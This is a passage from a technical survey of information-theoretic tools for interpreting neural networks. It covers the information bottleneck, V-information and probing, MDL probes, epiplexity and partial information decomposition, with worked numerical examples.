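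They then trained the same network with a constraint on weight growth that kept the neurons from saturating. The clusters and the compression both disappeared, and accuracy was 98%. The unconstrained network's test error had started to rise late in training while two of its layers were still compressing. This comparison covers only two small networks, but it shows that compression isn't necessary for good generalisation. Clustering didn't require saturation either, since a purely linear version of the network also formed clusters and lost information.

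Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by using quantised training, with 256 levels per neuron. On the original task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. So the disagreement partly reflected real differences between networks, and better estimators alone could not have settled it.

Lorenzen and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 ReLU neurons. It showed small compression phases but reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, and their information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. Compression was therefore visible mainly where the architecture forced it, with some loss of accuracy. They concluded that the information bottleneck, when computed exactly, is "a limited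 tool for analysing deep learning".

#### Work since 2025

Researchers have recently tended to change the measure. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) revisits Saxe and colleagues' experiments with a modified objective and reports clear compression phases in many settings where the standard objective doesn't show them. The new objective may describe learning better, but these results don't support the original claim, which was about I(X;T).

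In *Learning is Forgetting* (2025), Conklin and colleagues argued that training a language model is a form of lossy compression. They report that pretraining brings models close to the bottleneck's theoretical limit for predicting the text that follows, and that closeness to this limit helps to predict scores on standard tests. Since Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts almost never produce identical activations, the model must be compressing information at some limited resolution, as in the earlier experiments with bins. A compression score also doesn't show which distinctions the model has kept.

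### When the input determines the label

In many datasets every input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2019) shows that most of the trade-off disappears in this case.

By the data processing inequality, T can't have more information about Y than it has about X, and it can't have more than H(Y). When Y is a function of X, a description can reach both limits by copying the label. The best possible descriptions with r bits about the input therefore have r bits about the target, until r reaches H(Y) and further bits add nothing. Up to that point the objective equals

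r − βr = (1 − β)r.

If β is below 1, the minimum is at r = 0, and T is constant. If β is above 1, the minimum is at r = H(Y), and T keeps only the label. At β = 1, every value of r gives the same objective value. Unlike in the subject-line example, changing β doesn't add finer distinctions one by one. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest squaring the first term, so that the objective becomes r² − βr. Its minimum is at r = β/2, which increases smoothly with β until it reaches H(Y).

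Squaring doesn't make the descriptions more interesting. Suppose T gives the correct label for a randomly chosen half of the inputs and is blank for the rest. T then has H(Y)/2 bits of information about the input and the same amount about the target, which is optimal. For handwritten digits, at every level of compression, an optimal description can contain only the digit's name, left blank for some inputs. A researcher looking for loops and strokes would find none in it. The ideal that the definition relies on has only one feature, the label.

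The trade-off also can't appear across the layers of an accurate classifier. Every layer must carry nearly H(Y) bits about the label for the output to be accurate, so layers can differ only in how much information they keep about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that deterministic labels were a problem and made theirs slightly random. But the input still carried about 0.99 bits about a label with at most 1 bit of entropy, so their task was nearly deterministic.

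Text is less predictable, since many words can follow the same opening. But most long passages occur only once in a corpus, so if a researcher uses the corpus frequencies as the distribution, each of these passages again determines its next word. The same problem arises when the target is the network's own output, which the input determines by construction.

### From groups of inputs to features

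Even when the bottleneck has an interesting solution, its groups are not yet features, because they can be described by different sets of features. Suppose the probability that an email is spam depends on two yes-or-no properties, whether it asks for money and whether the sender is unknown, and each of the four combinations gives a different probability. The minimal sufficient statistic then has four groups. Most people would describe these groups with two features, one for each property. But recording whether the email asks for money and whether the two answers agree would identify the same groups with the same number of bits, so the bottleneck objective scores both descriptions equally.

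The bottleneck doesn't distinguish between individual neurons either. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat a whole layer as one variable because reversible changes to the layer preserve its information, even when the individual neurons encode entirely different features. They concluded that trying to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless". For researchers who want to explain a network through its features, this sets the problem aside. On its own, the standard bottleneck determines which distinctions between inputs are worth keeping and scores layers against that ideal, but it doesn't divide those distinctions into features or locate them in neurons.

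#### A separate channel for each variable

Murphy and Bassett's *distributed* information bottleneck goes some way towards naming parts. They describe it in *Information Decomposition in Complex Systems via Machine Learning*, published in 2024. The input consists of several variables X₁ to Xₙ, and each has its own description Uᵢ, computed from that variable alone. In the notation used above, the method minimises

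Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ) − β I(U₁,…,Uₙ;Y).

The method penalises the bits used to describe each variable separately, but predicts the target from all the descriptions together. It builds on the variational information bottleneck, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe for a single channel. A small network turns each value into a bell curve, and values whose curves overlap are hard to tell apart. Training penalises the difference between each curve and a fixed reference curve, which puts an upper limit on the bits sent. Another network predicts the target from random samples drawn from the curves.

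By changing β gradually, a researcher can see which variables receive bits first and which of their values remain distinct. If one variable is the hour at which an email arrived, the curves for all the daytime hours might overlap while those for the night stay separate from them. The researcher can then describe what was kept as the distinction between day and night, and measure how many bits it takes. Murphy and Bassett applied the method to a Boolean circuit and to a disordered material deforming under stress, and ranked the variation in each system by how much it revealed about the system's overall behaviour. Other researchers have adapted bottleneck objectives to search for circuits in neural networks.

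Separate channels also make deterministic targets less of a problem. A single description could copy the label, but a channel that sees only one variable can do so only if that variable determines the label. If Y is the XOR of two fair coins, one channel alone gives no information about Y, and the two together must send 2 bits to give 1 bit about Y. The bottleneck therefore keeps neither coin until β exceeds 2, and then it keeps both.

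Copied inputs are harder to interpret. If X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of a fair bit Y, sending the bit once is enough, and the objective is the same whichever channel sends it. One channel may therefore send the whole bit and the other nothing, even though the inputs are interchangeable. It would be wrong to conclude that the input whose channel sends nothing is irrelevant to Y.

The researcher also chooses the variables that the method works with. In the spam example, it reports distinctions in the request for money and the unknown sender if those are the variables, but if the researcher replaces the second variable with whether the two answers agree, it reports that instead. Applied to a layer's neurons, the method could show which differences in each neuron's activation help to predict the target, but it wouldn't show that some other direction through the layer gives a simpler account.

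## Should information count only if a limited reader can extract it?

An encrypted message and the original text carry the same mutual information about any subject, because unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. In practice, someone without the key learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used this example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to motivate *usable information*, or V-information, which counts only what predictors in a specified family V can extract. On this approach, a layer represents a concept to the extent that some predictor in V, here called a *reader*, can predict the concept from the layer's activations. A reader takes activations and returns a probability for each possible value of the concept.

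If readers had no limits, every layer of a language model would score nearly the same, because the activations are what *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input.

### The definition

Each reader f in V turns an input x into a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. It also gives a distribution f[∅] for when there is no input. If the correct value is y, the reader's *log loss* is −log₂ f[x](y). This is 0 bits if the reader gave y a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and 3.3 bits for one tenth. Xu and colleagues define the *predictive V-entropy* as the lowest expected log loss that readers in V can reach or approach, with and without the input:

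Hᵥ(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Hᵥ(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

V-information is the difference that the input makes:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y|∅) − Hᵥ(Y|X).

V must also allow a reader to ignore its input and always give the same distribution. A linear model does this when its weights are zero. This condition guarantees that V-information is never negative.

Mutual information does not distinguish the two earlier encodings of a whole number from 0 to 7, but V-information does when V is the set of linear readers. For a yes-or-no target, a linear reader adds a constant to a weighted sum of the activations and converts the result, s, to a probability with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a single neuron's activation equals the number, the best linear reader extracts only 0.035 bits about whether the number is odd. If one neuron is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for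 even ones, the best linear reader extracts the whole bit.

### Three properties

*V-information equals mutual information when V is unrestricted.* A reader's expected log loss exceeds H(Y|X) by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of Y given X and the reader's. If V contains every possible reader, one of them gives the true probabilities and has zero excess loss. Restricting V can only raise the V-entropy, so V-information is at most the mutual information as long as the remaining readers can match the overall frequencies of Y.

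Extractable information is asymmetric, meaning the amount can depend on which variable the reader predicts. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y records whether X is zero. They share 0.918 bits of mutual information. A linear reader can extract all of it when predicting X from Y but none when predicting Y from X, because zero lies between the other two values and no weighted sum can single it out. In cryptography the asymmetry can be extreme, since some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

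Computation can increase usable information, also called V-information. For example, decrypting a message adds usable information for a reader that can handle only ordinary text. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says it isn't one, since processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality still holds for mutual information and V-information doesn't have to obey it. V-information can therefore rise from one layer of an image classifier to the next, as the label becomes easier to read.

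### XOR with linear readers

In the XOR example, X₁ and X₂ are fair coins with values 1 and −1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. A linear reader computes s = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + b and assigns probability σ(s) to Y = 1. Its loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when Y = 1 and log₂(1 + eˢ) when Y = 0.

The coins differ for the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose scores are b + w₁ − w₂ and b − w₁ + w₂. These average b. The scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also average b. Both loss curves bend upwards, so spreading the scores around b can only increase the average loss. The best reader therefore sets both weights to zero, and its loss is lowest at b = 0, where it is 1 bit. Without any input the best loss is also 1 bit, so

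Iᵥ(X₁,X₂ → Y) = 1 − 1 = 0.

We now add a hidden layer with two neurons, ReLU(X₁ + X₂) and ReLU(−X₁ − X₂). Their sum is 2 when the coins agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the product X₁X₂. A linear reader of this layer can assign Y = 1 the probability σ(−wX₁X₂), which gives a loss of log₂(1 + e⁻ʷ) on every input. The loss is about 0.01 bits at w = 5 and approaches zero as w grows. The hidden layer therefore has 1 usable bit about Y, while the mutual information with Y is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

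Linear V-information can thus show at which layer a network has computed something. But a score of zero doesn't distinguish missing information from information a linear reader can't extract, since two coins unrelated to Y would also score zero.

### Probes and directions

Researchers were training *probes*, small models that predict a property of the input from a network's activations, before Xu and colleagues defined V-information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains how a probe estimates V-information. The researcher records activations on labelled inputs and trains a probe from V to minimise log loss, which approximates the search for the best reader. The probe's average loss on new inputs estimates Hᵥ(Y|X), and the label frequencies give Hᵥ(Y|∅).

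For example, a concept present in 10% of inputs has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a probe's average loss on new inputs is 0.12 bits, the estimated extractable information is 0.47 − 0.12 = 0.35 bits. A probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but its estimate is zero. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too low, because training may not find the best reader in the family. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the sampling error that are tighter for simpler families of readers.

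Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. Choosing linear readers expresses the hypothesis that features are directions. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear reader's output depends only on the activations' component along one direction. Linear V-information is therefore the most information a logistic reader can get from any single direction, and the further it falls below the concept's entropy, the further the hypothesis is from holding. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but little linearly usable information.

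Linear readers can still differ in how they turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a prediction. For numerical targets, Xu and colleagues consider readers that predict a bell curve of fixed width, centred on the weighted sum. V-information is then proportional to R², the fraction of variance that a linear regression explains. In the superposition example, where two rare features share the number h = f₁ − f₂, R² is only about half for the first feature. But a logistic reader using the same direction gets nearly all the information about that feature, because it only has to separate h = 1 from the other values.

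### Conditional and pointwise versions

A probe's high score on a layer may reflect only information in the word itself. "Table" is usually a noun, so a probe can guess its part of speech from the first layer of a language model, which does not use context. Subtracting the first layer's score from a deeper layer's can also mislead. If the deeper layer contained only the part-of-speech information that the word alone does not provide, it would score lower than the first layer, because ambiguous words are fairly rare.

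Hewitt and colleagues' solution is to give both probes the first layer's activations B. One probe also gets the deeper layer's activations T, and the other gets zeros in their place. The difference between their losses estimates the *conditional V-information*:

Iᵥ(T → Y|B) = Hᵥ(Y|B) − Hᵥ(Y|B,T).

They trained linear probes for five properties on two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. In ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first context-sensitive layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so half of the apparent drop came from information already in the word. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the word didn't supply also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same trend across layers.

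With linear readers, conditional V-information is of limited use for studying interactions between units. It is zero both for the XOR pair and for two copies of Y, so it can't distinguish units that work only in combination from units that duplicate each other. Conditional mutual information can, because it is zero only for the copies.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for single examples. If g is the best reader without the input and g′ is the best reader with it,

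PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

The average of these scores over all examples is the V-information. "Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information" uses the scores to study datasets, with V containing every version of a language model such as BERT that further training could produce. A negative score means that the reader gives the correct label a lower probability with the input than without it. In a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Wash you!" scored −4.6 bits for its label, "ungrammatical", which means that BERT gave that label about a twenty-fifth of the probability it would have given without seeing the sentence. Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabeled.

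The scores depend partly on the reader. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scores from different models correlated above 0.80, but on the grammar dataset the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. Overfitting also affects V-information more than accuracy. By the tenth pass through the sentence-pair training data, V-information was at its lowest for all four models while accuracy had fallen only slightly, because the models became less certain of the correct label before they started choosing the wrong one.

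### Counting the effort of finding a reader

V-information depends only on how well the best reader predicts, not on how hard that reader is to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed why this might matter with *control tasks*, which give each word a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model had no reason to learn these tags, but a probe can still predict them well by memorising each word's tag.

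In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that accounts for how hard the probe is to learn. Suppose a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. Voita and Titov calculated it in two ways.

In the *online code*, the sender transmits a small first block as if all K possible labels were equally likely, which takes log₂ K bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next, larger block with −log₂ p(y|x) bits per label. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns it early and the later blocks need few bits per label.

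In the *variational code*, the sender transmits the probe as well. The cost is

KL(β‖α) + E[−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where α is a distribution over the probe's weights that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the one that training produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the expectation averages over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels.

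The table gives results for ELMo, with code lengths in thousands of bits from the variational code.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags. The online code gave similar results.

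A researcher who uses code length still has to choose V, because they have to choose a type of probe. Code length also measures something different, namely how easily one can train a probe to read a property from a sample of a given size. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

### Usable information during training

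V-information can change during training even in a deterministic network, which made it attractive to researchers studying whether networks compress their inputs. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to decode each layer at successive stages of training.

In their first task, a network had to report whether the left or right target matched the dominant colour of a red and green checkerboard. The targets swapped colours at random, so the correct direction was the XOR of the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets. After training, the last layer of a small ReLU network had 1 usable bit about the direction and none about the dominant colour. The network needs the colour to compute the direction but can then discard it. Networks that had first learned to report the colour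 kept some usable information about it.

They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset to report only whether the class number was odd or even. Usable information about the exact class rose early in training, then fell after about 100 passes through the data until almost nothing remained beyond the odd-or-even answer. The fall didn't happen when each weight update used 256 or more images, or when the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was 0.01 instead of 0.1. They also saw no clear rise and fall on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

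Kleinman and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 result consistent with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's theory that networks first learn about their inputs and then compress them. The result supports a modified version of that theory, because a fall in usable information may only mean that the exact class has become too hard for a small decoder to extract.

### Recent work on language models

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses V-information to track how information from the context moves through the layers of several language models. It measures how easily a reader can predict the correct answer Y from each layer's activations T. Hᵥ(Y|∅) is the same for every layer, so Hᵥ(Y|T) alone is enough to compare them.

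*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own readout, the final step that turns activations into predictions. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a logistic probe could detect whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the readout's verb predictions reflected this. The gap was visible at training step 512.

The paper also swapped readouts between stages of training in a smaller model, Pythia-1B. The readout from step 1,000 predicted the next token from step-256 activations better than the step-256 readout did, lowering the loss by 1.50 nats, or about 2.2 bits. For step-512 activations, the improvement was 0.15 nats. The activations therefore contained information that a reader of the same form could extract but the model's current readout didn't.

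These results concern the information available in a model's activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the information the model uses in its output, and treats a probe's performance as a lower bound on the information available but not the information used.

### Which readers should V contain?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued for using the strongest probe available. Any probe's score is a lower bound on mutual information, so the best probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, it does not matter whether a probe reveals linguistic structure or learns the task itself.

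They acknowledged that, as long as different sentences produce different activations, a perfect probe would get the same score from BERT as from the sentence itself, so the score would tell us only about language and not about BERT.

Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Because the word can be recovered from BERT's activations, they should contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's numbers do. But BERT had the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the relation between activations and parts of speech from limited data. They called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction and mentioned V-information as a possible existing attempt. Hewitt and colleagues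 took the same difficulty as a reason to stop treating mutual information as the goal of probing.

Other researchers prefer weak probes, because a strong probe may itself compute what they then attribute to the network. For the XOR pair, a probe with a hidden layer extracts 1 bit from the raw coins before the network has computed anything. Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing probes that perform well on the real task but poorly on the control task. Pimentel and colleagues objected that this penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. A weak probe can also miss information that the network can use.

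A third option is to match V to the network itself. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that an internal state doesn't represent something merely by carrying mutual information about it. One of Yetman's further conditions is that the system can exploit the information. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who can use it only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit that information. Applied to V-information, this suggests that V should depend on what the network's later parts can compute.

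Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, applied this idea using a probe with the same form as an attention head. The probe's attention weights score the possible grammatical links between words, and a syntax tree's probability is proportional to the product of the weights on its links. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, but far fewer from an untrained model. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits from the best model.

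With BERT's own attention weights instead of newly trained ones, no head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The matched family therefore shows what a component could extract with suitable weights, which may be much more than it extracts with the weights it has. The readout results from Pythia show a similar gap at the end of a network.

Matching V to a whole component also has a drawback for defining features. An MLP that reads the two raw coins could compute their XOR, so a matched family gives the coins 1 usable bit about the XOR, while a linear family gives them 0 until the network has computed it. If a feature is something the network has already computed, the linear score is more useful. A linear family also suits the transformer architecture because, apart from normalisation, attention heads and MLPs both start by forming weighted sums of the residual stream, so a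 linear reader is close to the first step of either.

Linear readers can test whether a concept has a direction. But any reversible linear change of coordinates leaves their V-information unchanged, so this measure doesn't distinguish the directions of individual neurons from any others.

### Epiplexity

V-information requires a researcher to choose a target. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Finzi and colleagues, proposes a measure of structure for observers with limited computing power that needs no target. Among the probabilistic models P that run within a time limit, it selects the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

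|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model in bits. The length of the selected model is the *epiplexity*, and the second term is the *time-bounded entropy*. A long string of random digits has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since there is no pattern for the model to describe. A string of zeros has little of either.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) explains the motivation that epiplexity shares with V-information: deterministic computation can't add information in Shannon's sense, yet models can learn useful behaviour from data that a program generates. Epiplexity measures what a limited observer has to learn to describe such data. If the observer already has the program's code, the epiplexity given that code can fall sharply, so the measure depends on prior knowledge as well as computing power.

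High epiplexity doesn't show that the structure in a dataset is meaningful. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the model part of the code was several times longer for random tags than for real ones, because the probe had to store each word's tag. A long list of arbitrary tags would also have high epiplexity if the words recurred often enough to make storing the list worthwhile. Finzi and colleagues state that the measure doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. Epiplexity is also a single total for a whole dataset, so it doesn't identify individual features or the units that represent them.

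## How does partial information decomposition divide information among neurons?

Conditional mutual information can distinguish two neurons that copy a bit from two neurons that encode it as an XOR, but it can fail when the same two neurons do some of each. *Partial information decomposition* (PID) is designed to measure each kind of interaction separately, even when they occur together.

### Two systems with identical mutual information

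*Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) constructs two systems that differ in structure but match in every entropy and every mutual information. Each system has three two-bit variables, which can stand for two units, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y.

In the *dyadic* system, every pair of variables shares a private bit. If a, b and c are fair coin tosses, then

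X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (a, c), Y = (b, c).

In the *triadic* system, all three variables share one bit, and the target's other bit is the XOR of the units' other bits. If s, u and v are fair coin tosses, then

X₁ = (s, u), X₂ = (s, v), Y = (s, u XOR v).

The two units together determine the target in both systems. In the dyadic system, each unit supplies a different half of the target. In the triadic system, both units supply the same half, s, and neither alone gives any information about the other half.

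Any single variable in either system has an entropy of 2 bits. Any two variables together have 3 bits, because they reveal all three coins. For example, X₁ and Y in the triadic system reveal s, u and u XOR v, and v follows from the last two. All three variables together also have 3 bits. Every mutual information, conditional or not, is a sum or difference of these entropies, so the systems agree on all of them. For example,

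I(X₁;Y) = H(X₁) + H(Y) − H(X₁,Y) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

In both systems, each unit carries 1 bit about the target, the pair carries 2 bits, and each unit still carries 1 bit when the other is known.

James and Crutchfield describe how this could mislead a neuroscientist. Suppose three probes each touch two neurons and report which of the two are active. The usual measures couldn't distinguish three synchronised pairs of neurons from one synchronised trio alongside another trio that follows the XOR rule. Of more than two dozen measures they surveyed, five distinguished the two systems, including PID. They also tried ten standard algorithms for inferring dependency networks, and all ten returned three unconnected variables for both systems.

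The difference matters if an observer can see only one unit. The observer has 1 bit of information about the target in either system. In the dyadic system, that bit is b or c, depending on which unit the observer sees. In the triadic system, it is always s, and the observer cannot determine the XOR bit.

### Four atoms and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010) introduced PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. For two units, it divides their joint information about a target into four *information atoms*. *Bits and Pieces* (Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh, 2020) explains that there are exactly four because any piece of the joint information may or may not be part of what X₁ carries alone, and may or may not be part of what X₂ carries alone.

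| Part of X₁'s information? | Part of X₂'s information? | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Redundant, R |
| Yes | No | Unique to X₁, U₁ |
| No | Yes | Unique to X₂, U₂ |
| No | No | Synergistic, S |

The atoms have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

If no atom is negative, these equations are sometimes enough to determine all four. When both units are copies of a fair bit Y, all three left-hand sides equal 1. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U₂ + S = 0, so U₂ and S are both zero. Subtracting the second from the third shows that U₁ is also zero, so the whole bit is redundant. For the XOR pair, the first two left-hand sides are zero, so R, U₁ and U₂ are zero and the whole bit is synergistic.

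*Quantifying Synergistic Information* (Griffith, 2014) gives an example of purely unique information, in which the target consists of two independent bits and each unit holds one of them. The left-hand sides of the equations are then 1, 1 and 2, the same as in the dyadic and triadic systems. The equations allow any value of R from 0 to 1, with U₁ = U₂ = 1 − R and S = R. All the information is unique at R = 0, while R = 1 gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, which is the intuitive description of the triadic system.

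In general, there are three equations for four unknowns. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) points out that the equations still hold if any amount is added to both R and S and subtracted from both U₁ and U₂. If no atom may be negative, R is at most the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y), and at least the larger of zero and I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y).

To determine the atoms, a researcher needs a fourth quantity, usually a *redundancy measure*, which is a formula that calculates R from the joint distribution of the units and the target. The equations then give the other three atoms.

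### Synergy minus redundancy

An older way to look for synergy is to subtract the two single informations from the joint information. In terms of the atoms,

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = S − R.

A positive result shows that synergy exceeds redundancy, but it doesn't give the amount of either. The result is zero for both of James and Crutchfield's systems. The dyadic system has neither synergy nor redundancy, while the triadic system has one bit of each, and the two cancel.

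Conditional mutual information also mixes two atoms, since I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S. It distinguishes the copies from the XOR pair only because neither pair has unique information.

An example from Williams and Beer shows how the difference can hide synergy. Suppose an image is equally likely to show a cat, a dog or a bird. One neuron fires only for cats and another only for dogs. Each carries 0.918 bits about the animal, and together they identify it, which takes 1.585 bits. The difference is 1.585 − 0.918 − 0.918 = −0.252, which suggests redundancy. But an observer can recognise a bird only by seeing that both neurons are silent, so the neurons also carry synergistic information.

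Williams and Beer's redundancy measure, I_min, finds both kinds of information. For each animal, it calculates how much each neuron's response reduces the surprise of that animal, takes the smaller figure, and averages over the animals. When the image shows a cat, the cat neuron raises the cat's probability from 1/3 to 1, a gain of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The dog neuron's silence raises it only to 1/2, a gain of 0.585 bits, so the smaller figure is 0.585. It is also 0.585 for a dog, with the neurons' roles swapped. For a bird, both neurons are silent and each provides 0.585 bits, so the average is R = 0.585 bits. Each neuron has 0.918 − 0.585 = 0.333 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.333 bits are synergistic.

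### The AND gate

A simpler redundancy measure takes the smaller of the two mutual informations:

R = min[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)].

This is *minimum mutual information*, or MMI. It sets R as high as the equations allow without making an atom negative.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 only when both are 1. A neuron can compute this AND function as ReLU(X₁ + X₂ − 1). Y is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits, and the two inputs together carry all of it. If X₁ is 0, then Y must be 0. If X₁ is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X₁ is therefore half a bit on average, and

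I(X₁;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311.

X₂ carries the same amount, so MMI gives

R = min(0.311, 0.311) = 0.311

U₁ = U₂ = 0.311 − 0.311 = 0

S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5.

The half-bit of synergy is the information that an observer who has seen only X₁ still needs from X₂, on average. Half the time X₁ is 1, and X₂ then settles a question worth one bit. The older difference, synergy minus redundancy, is 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. As *Multivariate information measures* (2011) notes, this difference shows only synergy in this gate, even though the gate also has 0.311 bits of redundancy.

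Two independent coins can have redundant information about a target. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach to the Specification of Neural Goal Functions* (2015) explains that redundancy can have two origins. The inputs may share information with each other, as copies do, or the mechanism that computes the target may create the redundancy. The AND gate is an example of the second origin. A 0 on either input makes the output 0, so when both inputs are 0, either one alone determines the output.

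*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) disputes this interpretation, arguing that independent inputs can't be redundant. For the AND gate, it assigns 0.311 bits of unique information to each input and 0.189 bits of synergistic information. Both answers satisfy the three equations, and researchers still disagree about which redundancy measure to use.

MMI is well justified when the sources and a single-number target have a joint Gaussian distribution. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing in static and dynamical Gaussian systems* (2014) proves that, in this case, MMI is the only possible definition of R that depends only on how each source relates to the target separately. Neural activations are often far from Gaussian, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) warn in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that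 MMI may not be appropriate then, though it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

### Separating the dyadic and triadic systems

MMI doesn't distinguish James and Crutchfield's two systems. In both, each unit carries 1 bit about the target, so MMI assigns them 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. This is wrong for the dyadic system, where one unit supplies b, the other supplies c, and the two coins are unrelated. Griffith warns that two units can provide the same amount of information without providing the same information. Williams and Beer's measure also gives both systems the same atoms.

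James and Crutchfield used a measure that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. It defines U₁ as the minimum of I(X₁;Y|X₂) over all joint distributions that preserve each unit's joint distribution with the target. A unit therefore has unique information only if, in every such distribution, it adds information about the target beyond what the other unit provides.

In the dyadic system, X₁ must reveal b and X₂ must reveal c to preserve each unit's relation to the target. X₁ therefore adds 1 bit to what X₂ reveals under every allowed rearrangement, so U₁ = 1. In the triadic system, u and v can be replaced with coin flips unrelated to the target. This preserves each unit's own relation to the target because u alone and v alone were already uninformative. Each unit then reveals only s, so X₁ adds nothing to X₂ and U₁ = 0. The equations then give the remaining atoms.

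| System | Redundant | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triadic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation needs only the probabilities of the variables' four possible values. A researcher doesn't have to know that each value is made up of two bits, which is useful because a neuron's activations come with no such breakdown.

James and Crutchfield still don't consider PID a complete extension of information theory, because it requires someone to pick a target. The triadic system contains 3 bits, but the decomposition classifies only the 2 bits in the target.

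The atoms also depend on the target. In Williams and Beer's animal example, the two neurons have 0.333 bits of synergistic information about the animal. If the target is instead the cat neuron's activity, the animal alone determines it, so the animal and the dog neuron have no synergistic information about it. In a network, two neurons could therefore have redundant information about the label but synergistic information about a neuron in the next layer.

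### Three or more units

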